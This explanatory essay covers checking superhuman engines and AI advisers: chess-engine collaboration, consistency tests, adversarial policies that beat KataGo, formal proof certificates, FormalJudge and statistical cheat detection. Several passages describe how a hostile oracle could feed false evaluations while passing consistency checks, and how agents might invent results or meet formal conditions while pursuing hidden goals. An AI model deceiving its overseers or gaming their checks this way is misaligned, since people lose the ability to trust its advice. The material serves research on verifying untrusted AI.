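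The 33rd final lasted almost three years. Tani (2025) explains in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that ten players shared the title because they had drawn every game except the one against Alexander Dronov, a former champion who died during the event. In the 2026 report, Tani writes that 54% of the games in the 34th final had finished, "unfortunately all in draws!" More broadly, Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, puts the share of draws at around 98% in many correspondence tournaments.

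So many draws make it almost impossible to tell whether the human contributes anything. If 98% of games are drawn, a player who wins all the rest still scores only 51%, which is a lead of about 7 Elo points. To be reasonably sure that this wasn't luck, we would want the player to win at least six decisive games without losing any, which would happen only one time in 64 against an equal opponent. At one decisive game in fifty, this would take about 300 games, but a player in a world final gets 16 games in three years.

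The draws are therefore consistent with people adding nothing, so that each game is in effect one engine against another. They are also consistent with people still finding better moves than an engine would, but not good enough to beat an opponent who defends with an engine. Games at this level may be so likely to end in a draw that a slightly better move doesn't change the result.

People who know correspondence chess disagree about how well someone could play by relying on an engine. The blog post *Correspondence Chess in the 2020s* (Chess for All Ages, 2021) argues that a club player rated 1500 who could afford and assemble a powerful enough computer would immediately be one of the best correspondence players in the world. Edwards calls it a fantasy that someone could draw with correspondence players by running Stockfish on a laptop, and challenges anyone who believes it to prove it. These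 claims are compatible, because a laptop is much weaker than the computer the blog post describes. Edwards himself used two servers that together could examine nearly 100 million positions a second. He also blames the poor results of Russian teams mainly on sanctions that kept them from buying fast computers, which suggests that hardware matters a great deal.

Edwards's best example of a human contribution is a game he played in 2017 against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion. On move 12, Edwards wanted to put a bishop on d3. Engines rejected the move, even after days of analysis, because Black could reply with a sequence that trapped a white knight. But at the end of that sequence, White could sacrifice the bishop on h7 and win by force. When Edwards had the engine search deeply from the position after the sacrifice, it evaluated that position as winning for White.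 He was well placed to think of this because he had written a book about the sacrifice.

The engine had apparently stopped examining the line before it reached the sacrifice. Search programs have to skip most lines to look far ahead in the others, and a person can help by pointing them to a line they have dropped. Lobanov's computer also missed the sacrifice, and Edwards won.

This game shows only that a human could improve on an engine in 2017, when Stockfish had no neural network. In the other article, Edwards writes that the new engines have changed everything, and that the main remaining hope for people may be to manoeuvre for a long time in positions where the pawns are fixed. In his example from the world final, he found a plan that he believed would win, but the fifty-move rule would have let his opponent claim a draw before he could complete it. He tried something else, and the game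 was drawn after 119 moves. A contributor to the forum thread *Correspondence ICCF Champion Vs Top Engine ?* similarly says that openings where engines go wrong have become rare but still exist, and that players usually find them with the help of another engine.

The obvious test would be to give two players the same engine and computer, and let only one of them change the engine's moves. Starting from slightly lopsided openings, with each player playing both colours, would reduce draws. The difference in scores would then measure the contribution of the player who could change the moves.

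### Why overriding a stronger engine usually makes things worse

Outside chess, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, they divided each difference in performance by its standard deviation, a measure called Hedges' g.

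On average, the teams did much better than people alone (augmentation of 0.64) but somewhat worse than the better of their two members (synergy of −0.23). Synergy was +0.46 when the people were better than the AI and −0.54 when the AI was better.

Vaccaro and colleagues discuss a group of experiments that shows the contrast well, because it used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

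| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. People could tell which of the AI's bird classifications were wrong, but with hotel reviews they were only slightly better than chance, so they had little basis for rejecting its answers.

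Results varied enormously between experiments, and most of that variation remains unexplained, so −0.54 can't be used to predict the result for any particular task. Vaccaro and colleagues also left out tasks that only a team can do, because they needed results for the human and the AI working alone. They covered experiments published before mid-2023. AI now outperforms humans at many more tasks, so the negative figure is more relevant than it was then.

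The harm can be worked out for a single decision. Let q be the probability that a person who overrides the engine is right to do so. A correct override gains G and a wrong one loses L. Overriding helps on average only if

q > L / (G + L)

If a correct override typically gains 20 centipawns and a wrong one loses 60, q has to be above 75%. If the gain and the loss are equal, it has to be above 50%.

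As engines improve, q falls even if the person's judgement stays the same. Suppose a player catches half of the engine's bad moves and wrongly rejects 2% of its good ones. If the engine makes 100 bad moves in a thousand, the player catches 50 of them and rejects 18 good moves, so 74% of the overrides are correct. If a better engine makes only 10 bad moves in a thousand, the player catches 5 and rejects about 20 good ones, so only 20% are correct. This example overstates the player's accuracy with the better engine, because its remaining mistakes would also be harder to notice.

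Ciancarini and Pareschi describe a person in this position as an "asymmetric error channel" because the person has few opportunities to improve the engine's choice and many to spoil it. They point out that the boundary between helping and harming shifts as the engine gets stronger. Advanced chess may have been a good idea in 1998 and a bad one twenty years later, even if the players were no different.

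The people with the most chess knowledge may find it hardest to stop overruling their engines. Behavioral Scientist's *Don't Touch the Computer* reports that some grandmasters did badly in freestyle tournaments because they interfered too often, while the best freestyle players overruled their engines only a few times a game. The article also describes an experiment by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues in which people predicted the success of business students. Most chose not to use an algorithm they had already seen outperform them, even though this cost them money. The researchers suggested that people had paid more attention to the algorithm's apparently stupid mistakes than to their own ordinary ones.

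Overriding a machine makes sense when a person has relevant information that the machine lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a model that predicts with 90% confidence that someone will go to the cinema on Friday. Anyone who knows that the person has just broken a leg would be right to ignore the prediction. But people find such exceptions far too often. And within a game of chess, a person has little information that the engine lacks, since the whole position is on the board.

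### What people can still contribute

Ciancarini and Pareschi argue that people can remain useful by choosing goals, tools and questions, even when they should leave the choice of moves to the engine. Edwards's bishop move began with a useful question. He had an idea, made the engine examine it, and played it after the engine's evaluation supported him. If the idea had been bad, he would have lost only some computing time. A player can therefore test a hundred bad ideas to find one good one, although playing them all untested would be disastrous.

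This method relies on an honest engine. A hostile oracle could rate the good idea as losing and a bad one as winning, and the person who asked would be no safer than someone who took its first suggestion.

An engine can't take over the choice of goal just by becoming stronger. A player who needs a win in the last round should avoid a line that leads to a forced draw, even if the engine gives it the same 0.00 as a complicated position. The tournament that Nickel describes, which began in November 2025, changes the goal for everyone by using Venceslav Rutar's scoring system, which distinguishes between draws. As Rutar and a reader explain in the comments on Nickel's article, a win is worth 5 points to 0, a draw with extra material 3 to 1, and an equal draw 2 to 2. An engine set only to win or draw might treat the two kinds of draw as the same. A player can look for lines that keep an extra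 pawn and use the engine only to check whether they are safe.

The formula for synergy leaves out the human's contribution in choosing the goal, because it compares the human, the engine and the team on a measure that somebody has already chosen. Negative synergy shows that a person shouldn't change the engine's moves, but not that they should have no say in the goal.

There is much less evidence about how well people do when they are limited to the parts they are good at. Only 3 of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed divided the work between the human and the AI in advance. Average synergy in these was +0.22, but the uncertainty ranged from −0.42 to +0.87, so dividing the work could plausibly have helped a lot or done harm. Vaccaro and colleagues also found average synergy of +0.19 for tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, and −0.27 for decisions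 between given options. The difference was significant, but the +0.19 was not significantly above zero.

### Whether people learn what engines know

A person who understood what an engine knows could check more of its advice. There is good evidence that people learn something from engines, but it's less clear what they learn.

The strongest evidence on whether computers caused players to improve comes from early chess computers, which people used as opponents. In *Training with AI Competing Against Humans*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) used the fact that these computers reached players at different times. If players improve when they get access, while similar players without access don't, the computers are a more likely cause than some change that affected everyone. Gaessler and Piezunka found that the computers helped players improve by replacing human training partners, who were hard to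 find. But the computers didn't make typically human mistakes, so players didn't learn to exploit those mistakes by training against them.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, studied a much stronger kind of program in the board game Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, and other superhuman programs soon followed. Shin and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, and scored each one with KataGo, a superhuman Go program:

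decision quality = 100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move)

If KataGo's own choice would give a 55% chance of winning and the professional's move gives 52%, the move scores 97%.

Decision quality changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Professionals also began to leave familiar sequences earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues call a move novel if it is the first in its game to create a sequence found in no earlier game in their database. Novel moves had been about 0.6 percentage points worse than other moves on average. After 2016, their quality rose by about 1.1 points, compared with about 0.6 for other moves, so the gap almost disappeared. These changes are small for a single move, but they add up over the 30 moves by each player that the researchers examined in each game.

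Memorising the programs' moves can't explain all of the players' improvement, so the professionals must have learned something that they could apply to new positions. Shin and colleagues found that about 60% of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and that these moves improved too. So did moves 21 to 50, although 99% of games had reached a new sequence by move 21. Players also chose better replies immediately after an opponent had departed from KataGo's preferred line.

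The professionals may still not have understood what they learned. Someone who picked up a good rule of thumb from a program without knowing why it worked would pass all of these tests. Using KataGo as the judge could also exaggerate the improvement. Players who study with similar programs will tend to learn the moves that KataGo rates highly, and if the programs share a mistake, learning it will look like improvement. This probably accounts for little of the rise, because KataGo is so much stronger than any professional, but the study can't rule it out.

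The timing makes it likely that AI caused most of the improvement, but doesn't prove it, because all the professionals got access to the programs at about the same time, leaving no comparison group. Anything else that changed in professional Go around 2016 could have contributed. Shin and colleagues also leave open whether playing more novel moves made players better or becoming better led them to try more novel moves.

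Engines would be easier to learn from if people could follow the lines they recommend. Barthelemy measured the difficulty of a line by its entropy, using the model described earlier, in which a player's chance p of finding the best move depends on how much better it is than the second best. The entropy of a line of eight half-moves is

S = −log₂(p₁ × p₂ × … × p₈)

An entropy of 0 bits means every move is obvious, and 8 bits means every move is a coin toss between two options. Barthelemy treated 4 bits, or 16 equally likely paths, as about the limit of what a person can handle. The earlier example, with a gap of 50 centipawns at every move, has an entropy of about 5.5 bits for the beginner and less than 0.1 bits for the expert.

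In the World Rapid Championship games, average entropy was between 6 and 7 bits for beginners at every stage, while for experts it started at around 4 bits and fell as the opening ended. Experts had the most trouble when the evaluation was close to zero. About 64% of the positions had evaluations within 100 centipawns of equality, so an engine's advice may be hardest to follow in the positions where players need it most.

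The study was not an experiment on people, and the difference between beginners and experts follows largely from the values that Barthelemy chose for them. The positions came from games between some of the world's best players, and beginners reach different ones. The study can't show that difficult lines cause people to play badly or learn less. A player who finds every move in an easy line may still not know why the moves are good.

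Another approach is to look inside the program for ideas that people can learn. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe an experiment in which Schut and colleagues (2025) did this with AlphaZero's neural network. The network produces many internal numbers when it evaluates a position. Schut and colleagues looked for patterns in these numbers, called concept vectors, that correspond to recurring ideas in its play. They kept the concepts that seemed teachable and absent from human games, then showed four elite grandmasters positions that illustrated them. The grandmasters performed better after studying these positions than before.

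This is more direct evidence than the Go study provides, because the researchers chose what to teach and tested the same people before and after. It shows that top players can learn something from a superhuman program that they probably couldn't have learned from human games. But four people are too few to tell how large the effect is, or how well the teaching would work for players who aren't grandmasters. Some of the improvement could also have come from practice with an unfamiliar kind of problem. A second group of grandmasters who studied equally difficult positions without the new concepts would help separate the effect of practice from the effect of learning the concepts.

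Schut and colleagues kept only the concepts that people had a good chance of learning, so the grandmasters' success doesn't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. If this filter removed most of the concepts that make the program strong, grandmasters could learn all the remaining ones and still be unable to check most of its moves.

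## Ways to test an engine without a stronger judge

People who can't tell whether an engine's move is good can still ask the engine for more answers and check whether they are consistent. How much they learn from this depends on how many mistakes the engine makes and whether it makes them on purpose.

### A program with one flaw

The computer scientists Lipton and Regan (2015) set a series of puzzles about this in *Playing Chess With the Devil*. In the first, a player called Alice has a program that plays perfectly except in one position, where it turns a win into a loss. For simplicity, there are no draws. Alice doesn't know which position that is, and she can't judge a position herself unless the game is nearly over. But she can set up any position and let the program play both sides to the end. Can she use the program to play perfectly?

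Before each of her moves, a player can test the engine's recommendation by trying every legal move and letting the engine finish the game against itself after each one. If the recommended move leads to a win for her, she plays it. If it leads to a loss but another move leads to a win, she plays that move. If every move leads to a loss, she plays the recommended move.

To see why this works, suppose first that the flaw is in Alice's current position, so the recommended move throws away a win. That is the program's only error, so it will play the rest perfectly for both sides. The recommended move then leads to a loss and any winning move leads to a win, so Alice switches.

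Now suppose that the recommended move wins and the flaw comes later. The game may still end in a loss, because the program misplays Alice's side when it reaches the flawed position. Alice might then switch to another move that seems to win. That move really does win, because a false win would require the program to misplay her opponent's side, and in the one flawed position it is Alice's turn. (The argument assumes that games don't circle back to where they started.)

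With thirty legal moves and games that last another 80 half-moves, Alice needs about 2,400 of the program's moves to choose one of her own. That is little work for a computer, and the method works because she tests the program from the position in which she has to move. Testing it on a random sample of positions would be much less useful. If the program went wrong in one position in a million, a sample of 10,000 would contain no error 99% of the time.

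This test can fail if the program makes a second error. Suppose the program recommends a losing move and then, playing the opponent's side, misses the only refutation. Alice wins the test game, so she plays the losing move in the real one. A hostile oracle would do this on purpose, because Alice relies on it to play her opponent's side as well as her own.

Alice could run the same test at every position along that game, which would show that her opponent had a better reply. Lipton and Regan think this would handle two errors in the same line of play, but the work then grows with the square of the game's length. Regan (2015), in *Games With Oracles That Lie*, states a more general theorem. If a program makes at most k errors across all possible continuations, a player can use it to play perfectly, but the time needed grows exponentially with both k and the length of the game, h. With two programs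 that make at most k errors between them, the time grows as h^k. For h = 80, that is 6,400 steps for two errors and over 3 billion for five, ignoring constant factors. Both results assume at most k errors, but a hostile oracle can make as many as it needs.

Two programs help most when one of them is perfect, even if Alice doesn't know which. Suppose she has two legal moves, and each program plays the game out after each one. If both programs report a win after the same move, that move wins, because one of the reports is from the perfect program. If both report a loss after the same move, she plays the other move.

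In the remaining case, each program reports a win for a different move. Lipton and Regan left this open for a faulty program whose errors are in separate lines of play, but one extra game seems to settle it. Alice sets up the position after one of the two moves, and the program that calls it a win plays her side against the other program. If one program is perfect, it is right about who is winning and plays that side, so the result shows whether the move is good. If neither is perfect, the result may show only which one plays better.

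### Answers that should agree

Nobody knows how many errors a real engine makes, so Alice's guarantee doesn't apply to Stockfish or Leela. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for errors that a weak player could recognise without knowing the right answer. If two positions must have the same value but the engine evaluates them differently, at least one evaluation is wrong.

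They used four such checks. Rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change a position's value if there are no pawns and nobody can castle. Swapping the two sides' pieces, along with whose turn it is, only exchanges the players' roles. A forced move can't change the value either, because the player has no choice. And since an evaluation is supposed to assume the best play, making the engine's recommended move should barely change it.

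Fluri and colleagues tested Leela on 200,000 artificial positions without pawns and 400,000 middlegame positions from master games. Leela's scale runs from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, so a difference of 0.5 equals 25 percentage points of expected score. The table shows how often the two evaluations differed by more than a given amount.

| Change to the position | Positions | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
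|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large failures were rare, but they could decide a game. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to zero because the move allowed White a mating attack. A player could have caught this mistake by entering the move on the engine's board before playing it.

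Leela examined only 400 positions for each of these evaluations, which is enough for superhuman play. More search made it more consistent. When it examined a single position, its evaluation changed by more than 0.25 after 11.2% of its recommended moves. That share fell to 0.2% with 400 positions and 0.03% with 3,200.

Random testing also missed many of the worst failures. When the engine searched 1,600 positions per evaluation, rotating or reflecting the board changed the evaluation by more than 0.5 in 0.05% of random cases. Fluri and colleagues then used a program that repeatedly altered boards to increase the difference between the two evaluations, and the share rose to between 0.2% and 0.5%.

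The researchers also found inconsistencies in Stockfish 15.1, but they limited it to about 81,000 positions per evaluation to match Leela's strength. The two servers that Edwards used for correspondence chess could examine that many positions in about a thousandth of a second.

Later work suggests that Stockfish's inconsistencies matter less in ordinary use. *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, 2025) repeated a different 2023 study, by Méndez and colleagues, that had found many of them. It got the same results under the original conditions, which included random positions and a search only ten half-moves deep. But when Stockfish searched twenty half-moves deep on 21,000 positions from online games, serious disagreements between its evaluations of reflected boards almost disappeared. When it ran for up to 15 minutes on each of 200 realistic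 positions, every disagreement went away. The 2025 study didn't retest Leela.

Most of the disagreements in shallow searches came from the order in which Stockfish considers moves. Alpha-beta search skips lines based on what it has already found, and reflecting the board changes what it finds first. When Martin and colleagues made Stockfish use the same order on both boards, over 95% of the disagreements in random positions disappeared at a depth of ten half-moves, and about two thirds of those in real games.

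They call this behaviour a feature rather than a bug, because a fixed order would slow the engine without making it stronger. But the cause matters little to someone relying on the evaluation. In a position from one of Carlsen's games, Stockfish at depth 20 gave one side an advantage of 0.66 pawns, but 2.17 when the sides were swapped. The discrepancy disappeared at greater depth. Strong players whom Martin and colleagues interviewed often searched to depth 25 or 30, but one said Chess.com's analysis stopped at 18.

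The same checks clearly expose weak evaluators. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave six language models 500 pairs of positions without pawns, each pair made up of a position and the same position rotated 180 degrees. The most consistent model gave evaluations within three pawns of each other for only 10.6% of the pairs. The models often declared the rotated position illegal.

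Passing the checks proves much less than failing them, because an engine can be consistently wrong. A program that evaluated every position as 0.00 would pass all four, and an engine that misjudges a type of position will usually misjudge its mirror image in the same way. In Hu and colleagues' other tests, GPT-5.1 was the most consistent model, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate.

A model can also improve on one check without becoming more consistent in general. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each forecasting question together with its opposite. Serious contradictions between the pairs fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but serious disagreements between different wordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. With only about 100 questions, the rise could be due to chance.

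A hostile oracle that knew about the checks could pass them easily. It would work out its false evaluation once and give the same answer for every rotated or reflected version of the position. To pass the recommended-move check, it would keep recommending bad moves for the opponent, so that the position kept looking good until checkmate.

### What endgame tables can settle

Endgame tables give the correct result for positions with up to seven pieces. Anyone can switch off an engine's access to these tables, have it choose a move in a million such positions, and count how often it turns a win into a draw or a draw into a loss.

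The tables also showed that expert opinion is an unreliable guide to the truth. Textbooks treated king and queen against king and rook as a routine win. In the late 1970s, the grandmaster Walter Browne tried to win this ending against a computer that Ken Thompson had given a complete table. Perfect play would have won in 31 moves, but Browne couldn't win within the fifty moves the rules allow. The computer often moved its rook away from its king, which human defenders had learned not to do. Browne studied the ending for two weeks, tried again, and captured the rook on the fiftieth move.

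In another ending, players believed for over a century that a knight could draw against two bishops from a defensive position that Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published in 1851. Thompson's table showed in the 1980s that the bishops win, though it can take 66 moves. Before then, a panel of grandmasters would have marked an engine's correct answer as a mistake.

A good score on these positions is only weak evidence of how well an engine plays the middlegame, where it has to rely much more on judgement. A hostile oracle would also make sure to score well on them.

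### Blind spots in Go programs

A superhuman program can have a weakness that ordinary games don't reveal. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs to beat KataGo, the Go program that Shin and colleagues used to score professionals' moves. The new programs could use KataGo's network to predict its replies, and one beat it in 97% of games. Yet they lost even to amateurs. Their most effective strategy was to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which it then failed to defend until it was too late.

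People can understand this trick and use it themselves. Someone who followed KataGo's advice could therefore have lost to an opponent who knew the trick, even though KataGo was an honest adviser and far stronger than both players.

The weakness has been hard to repair. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three approaches:

- KataGo's developer added examples of the trick to its training. The updated program stopped losing to the original attacker, but Tseng and colleagues trained a new one that beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.
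- The researchers trained an attacker and a defender against each other for nine rounds. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, then won 81% of its games. It won only 4% when the defender searched eight times as much, but another attacker still won 42% against a very deep search.
- They built a Go program with a different type of neural network, which turned out to have the same weakness.

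Training against known attacks mostly stopped those attacks, but new variations of the same trick got through. The variations look much alike to a human player. KataGo's training project released stronger networks in March and April 2026, but its announcements don't mention the weakness, and there seems to be no published test of whether it remains.

### Advice that comes with a proof

Some answers are easy to check even when they are hard to find. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some effort, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is right. The two factors are a certificate, meaning extra information that lets a weak checker confirm an answer without trusting its source.

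A mathematical proof can also be a certificate if it is written in a formal language that a computer can read. Each step must follow from the axioms, the definitions or earlier steps by one of a fixed set of rules, and a program called a proof checker rejects the proof if any step doesn't. The checker works without any knowledge of the subject or any ability to find the proof itself.

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. They used a computer to work through more than a thousand cases, more than anyone could check by hand, and some mathematicians were reluctant to accept the result. In 2005, Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner produced a formal proof of the theorem, and a proof checker confirmed every step. A hostile oracle could have withheld such a proof, but it couldn't have got a false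 one past a checker that worked correctly.

People still have to trust the checker, though they can check the proof with a second one written by someone else. They also have to make sure that the formal statement matches what they meant. The four-colour theorem, for example, assumes that each country is one connected piece. A map can need more than four colours if some countries have separate territories that must share a colour. Someone who overlooked this could easily misapply the theorem, and the checker would not catch the error. A mistake in a definition could be harder to spot. If the assumptions contradicted each other, a checker would accept a proof of anything. But people have to read only the statement and its definitions this carefully, and these are usually far shorter than the proof.

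A middlegame move rarely comes with anything similar. To prove that a move wins, the engine would have to give a good answer to every possible reply, then to every reply after that, until the end of the game. For a checkmate in two, this might mean thirty lines. If the opponent has thirty replies on each of twenty turns, there are 30^20 lines, about 3 × 10^29. Many of these would lead to the same positions, but nobody knows a general way to shorten such a proof enough. Even an honest engine couldn't supply one, because its evaluation is only an estimate.

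Complexity theory also gives a reason to expect no general shortcut. Regan points out that deciding who wins is PSPACE-complete for a version of chess on boards of any size. If every winning position in that game had a short proof that was quick to check, PSPACE would equal NP, the class of problems whose positive answers have such proofs. Most computer scientists believe the two classes are different. Particular positions on an ordinary board can still have short proofs. For example, if a wall of blocked pawns keeps every enemy piece out, the defender can show that the game is a draw by moving the king back and forth.

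In 1990, the cryptographer Adi Shamir proved that a weak checker can verify answers even to PSPACE problems by asking a powerful but untrusted source a series of partly random questions. Today's engines couldn't answer such questions about a chess position, because the calculations would be about as hard as solving the position completely.

### Formal checks on everyday tasks

Most of what people would ask an oracle isn't a theorem, but parts of a task can still have exact rules. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for checking what AI agents have done. A language model turns the user's request into precise conditions and extracts the relevant facts from the record of the agent's actions. A program called a solver then checks whether the facts meet the conditions.

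In their example, a user asks for a trip to Paris for at most $800 and adds that, if the trip involves a flight, the hotel booking must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a flight for $450 that arrives on March 16 and a hotel for $300 from March 15. The total of $750 is within the budget, but the hotel booking starts a day too early, so the solver rejects the plan.

The example also mistranslates the user's request. The user asked for the hotel booking to start on the day of arrival, but the formal condition also allows later dates. The solver would accept a booking from March 18, which would leave the traveller without a room for two nights.

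Zhou and colleagues compared FormalJudge with a language model that judged the agents' work directly. On a set of tasks where agents might invent results, FormalJudge matched the reference verdicts about 90% to 97% of the time, depending on the agent, compared with 61% to 71% for the direct judge. With FormalJudge, a small model could detect deception by a model ten times its size with over 90% accuracy. But the reference verdicts came from a majority vote of three language models, including the one both methods used in the first comparison, so these figures measure agreement with AI judges that could be wrong.

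FormalJudge's solver ignores the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't make it approve a bad plan. The language model that supplies the facts can still misread the record. Zhou and colleagues found that most of the remaining errors came from this step or from translating the request. They also warn that people could design agents to satisfy the formal conditions while pursuing hidden goals.

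The method works best when the record contains the facts that matter, such as prices and dates. If an oracle recommended a new drug, FormalJudge could check that the dose was within a stated limit and that the patient had no listed allergy to the drug, but it couldn't determine from the record whether the drug would work.

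## How hidden engine help is measured statistically

A chess cheat secretly follows an honest superhuman adviser, the engine. Tournament officials see only the moves, and most of them couldn't judge whether the moves are good. But they can check them with an engine, and then work out whether someone of the player's strength would have found so many good moves alone. Kenneth Regan has used a statistical model for this since 2011. It was the only method that FIDE, the international chess federation, had approved when its *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) took effect.

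### Why agreement with an engine misleads

The simplest test is to count how often a player chooses the engine's top move, but honest players often choose it too. Regan (2025), in *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained*, expects a player rated 1400 to match Stockfish 16 on about 39% of moves, and one rated 2800 on about 61%. Matching 60% of moves over many games is therefore ordinary for Magnus Carlsen but very suspicious for a club player. If a fifth of positions have a forced or obvious best move that everyone finds, the expected rates in the other positions are about 24% and 51%.

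Players of similar strength can also face very different positions. Anatoly Karpov and Mikhail Tal shared first place at a tournament in Montreal in 1979, each scoring 12 points out of 18. Regan (2013) reports in *Statistics and Analytics in Chess* that Tal matched the engine on 61.6% of his moves, the highest rate in the tournament, and Karpov on 49.9%, the lowest. Karpov hadn't played badly. Given the positions he faced, Regan's model predicted a rate of only 51.0% for him, compared with 56.8% for Tal.

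A high match rate doesn't guarantee good results. At the 2012 Aeroflot tournament, Le Quang Liem matched the engine on 69.1% of his moves, about 7 percentage points more than the model predicted for a player rated 2700, but he scored 3.5 points out of 9.

*Chess, Chance and Conspiracy* (2007) had already pointed out that finding the best move means less when the move is obvious or there are few legal moves, and proposed adjusting for both. Regan's model makes these adjustments by giving every legal move a probability.

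### The probability of each move

An engine first evaluates the legal moves in a position. Let d be how much worse a move is than the best one, in pawns, so the best move has d = 0. Two numbers describe the player. The sensitivity s reflects how small a difference in value the player can notice, and a lower s is better. The consistency c reflects how reliably the player avoids clearly bad moves, and a higher c is better. In the basic form of the model, the probability of the i-th best move is

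p_i = p_1 × exp(−(d_i/s)^c)

where p_1 is the probability of the best move. The probabilities have to add up to 1, which determines p_1.

Suppose a player with s = 0.10 and c = 0.5 has three legal moves, of which the second-best loses 0.10 pawns and the worst loses 0.90 (all invented values). For the second-best move, (0.10/0.10)^0.5 is 1, and exp(−1) is about 0.368. For the worst move, (0.90/0.10)^0.5 is 3, and exp(−3) is about 0.050. The probability of the best move is therefore 1/(1 + 0.368 + 0.050), or 70.5%. The probability is 25.9% for the second-best move and 3.5% for the worst.

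Lowering s to 0.025 reduces these two probabilities to 11.9% and 0.2%. Raising c to 1 while keeping s at 0.10 leaves the probability of the small mistake about the same, at 26.9%, but reduces that of the large one to about 0.01%. Regan (2024), in *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess*, associates a low s with strategic skill like Karpov's, and a high c with an ability like Tal's to survive tactical complications.

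The basic form greatly underestimates how often people play the second-best and third-best moves. A double-log form comes much closer:

p_i = p_1^(exp((d_i/s)^c))

Each probability is now a power of p_1 instead of a multiple of it. In the example, exp(1) is about 2.72 and exp(3) is about 20.1, so p_1 has to satisfy

p_1 + p_1^2.72 + p_1^20.1 = 1

The solution is about 0.667. The table compares the two forms.

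| Move | Loss in pawns | Basic form | Double-log form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0 | 70.5% | 66.7% |
| Second-best | 0.10 | 25.9% | 33.3% |
| Worst | 0.90 | 3.5% | 0.03% |

With the same s and c, the double-log form makes the small mistake more likely and the large one much less likely. In practice, each form would need its own s and c. Regan and Haworth (2011) tried both forms in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* and preferred the double-log form, although it is often presented as a later refinement.

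Regan and Haworth also found that players make bigger mistakes, measured in pawns, when one side is already ahead. They therefore calculate d on a logarithmic scale, where an advantage of x pawns counts as ln(1 + x). A move that turns an equal position into a one-pawn disadvantage loses ln 2, or 0.69. A move that cuts an advantage from three pawns to two loses ln 4 − ln 3, or 0.29.

To connect s and c with ratings, they collected games in which both players were rated close to 2700, 2600 and so on down to 1600. They left out the first eight moves of each game, repeated positions, and positions where one side led by more than three pawns. The table shows some of their results for games from 2006 to 2009.

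| Rating | s | c | Matches, predicted | Matches, actual | Average loss, predicted | Average loss, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 0.080 | 0.513 | 56.2% | 56.3% | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| 2400 | 0.100 | 0.492 | 52.3% | 51.8% | 0.072 | 0.074 |
| 2000 | 0.143 | 0.464 | 46.9% | 46.1% | 0.110 | 0.115 |

The close agreement is some evidence that the model describes real play, because Regan and Haworth didn't choose s and c to reproduce these averages. The evidence would be stronger if they had made the comparison on games they hadn't used to fit the model.

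*Cheating Detection and Player Estimation* (Regan, 2024) describes a newer version of Regan's model, based on slow in-person games from 2010 to 2019, with a group of players for every 25 rating points from 1025 to 2825. It adds a third parameter related to how deeply a player thinks. People are more likely to play a bad move if it looks good in a shallow search. In about 15% of positions, the model now gives an inferior move a higher probability than the best one.

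The model's only information about the pieces or the board is the engine's evaluations. In *Psychometric Modeling of Decision Making Via Game Play*, Regan and Biswas treat it as a general model of how people choose between options whose values they can't fully see, and compare it with models of how people answer test questions.

### From probabilities to a z-score

Suppose a player makes 200 relevant moves in a nine-game tournament. In 40 of the positions the best move is obvious, and the model gives it a probability of 95%. In the other 160 it gives the best move 45%. The expected number of matches with the engine is the sum of these probabilities:

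40 × 0.95 + 160 × 0.45 = 110

Each position adds p × (1 − p) to the variance, which is therefore

40 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 160 × 0.45 × 0.55 = 41.5

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 6.4. If the player matches the engine 136 times, that is 26 more than expected, or 4.04 standard deviations.

This calculation treats the moves as independent, but successive moves often belong to one plan. A player who finds the right plan may match the engine several times in a row, so honest results vary more than the calculation suggests. Regan (2022), in *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, therefore lowers z-scores by 10% to 15%, which is equivalent to using a larger standard deviation:

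z = (actual matches − expected matches) / adjusted standard deviation

A 12% reduction lowers 4.04 to 3.55. An honest player would reach 4.04 about once in 37,000 performances, but 3.55 about once in 5,200.

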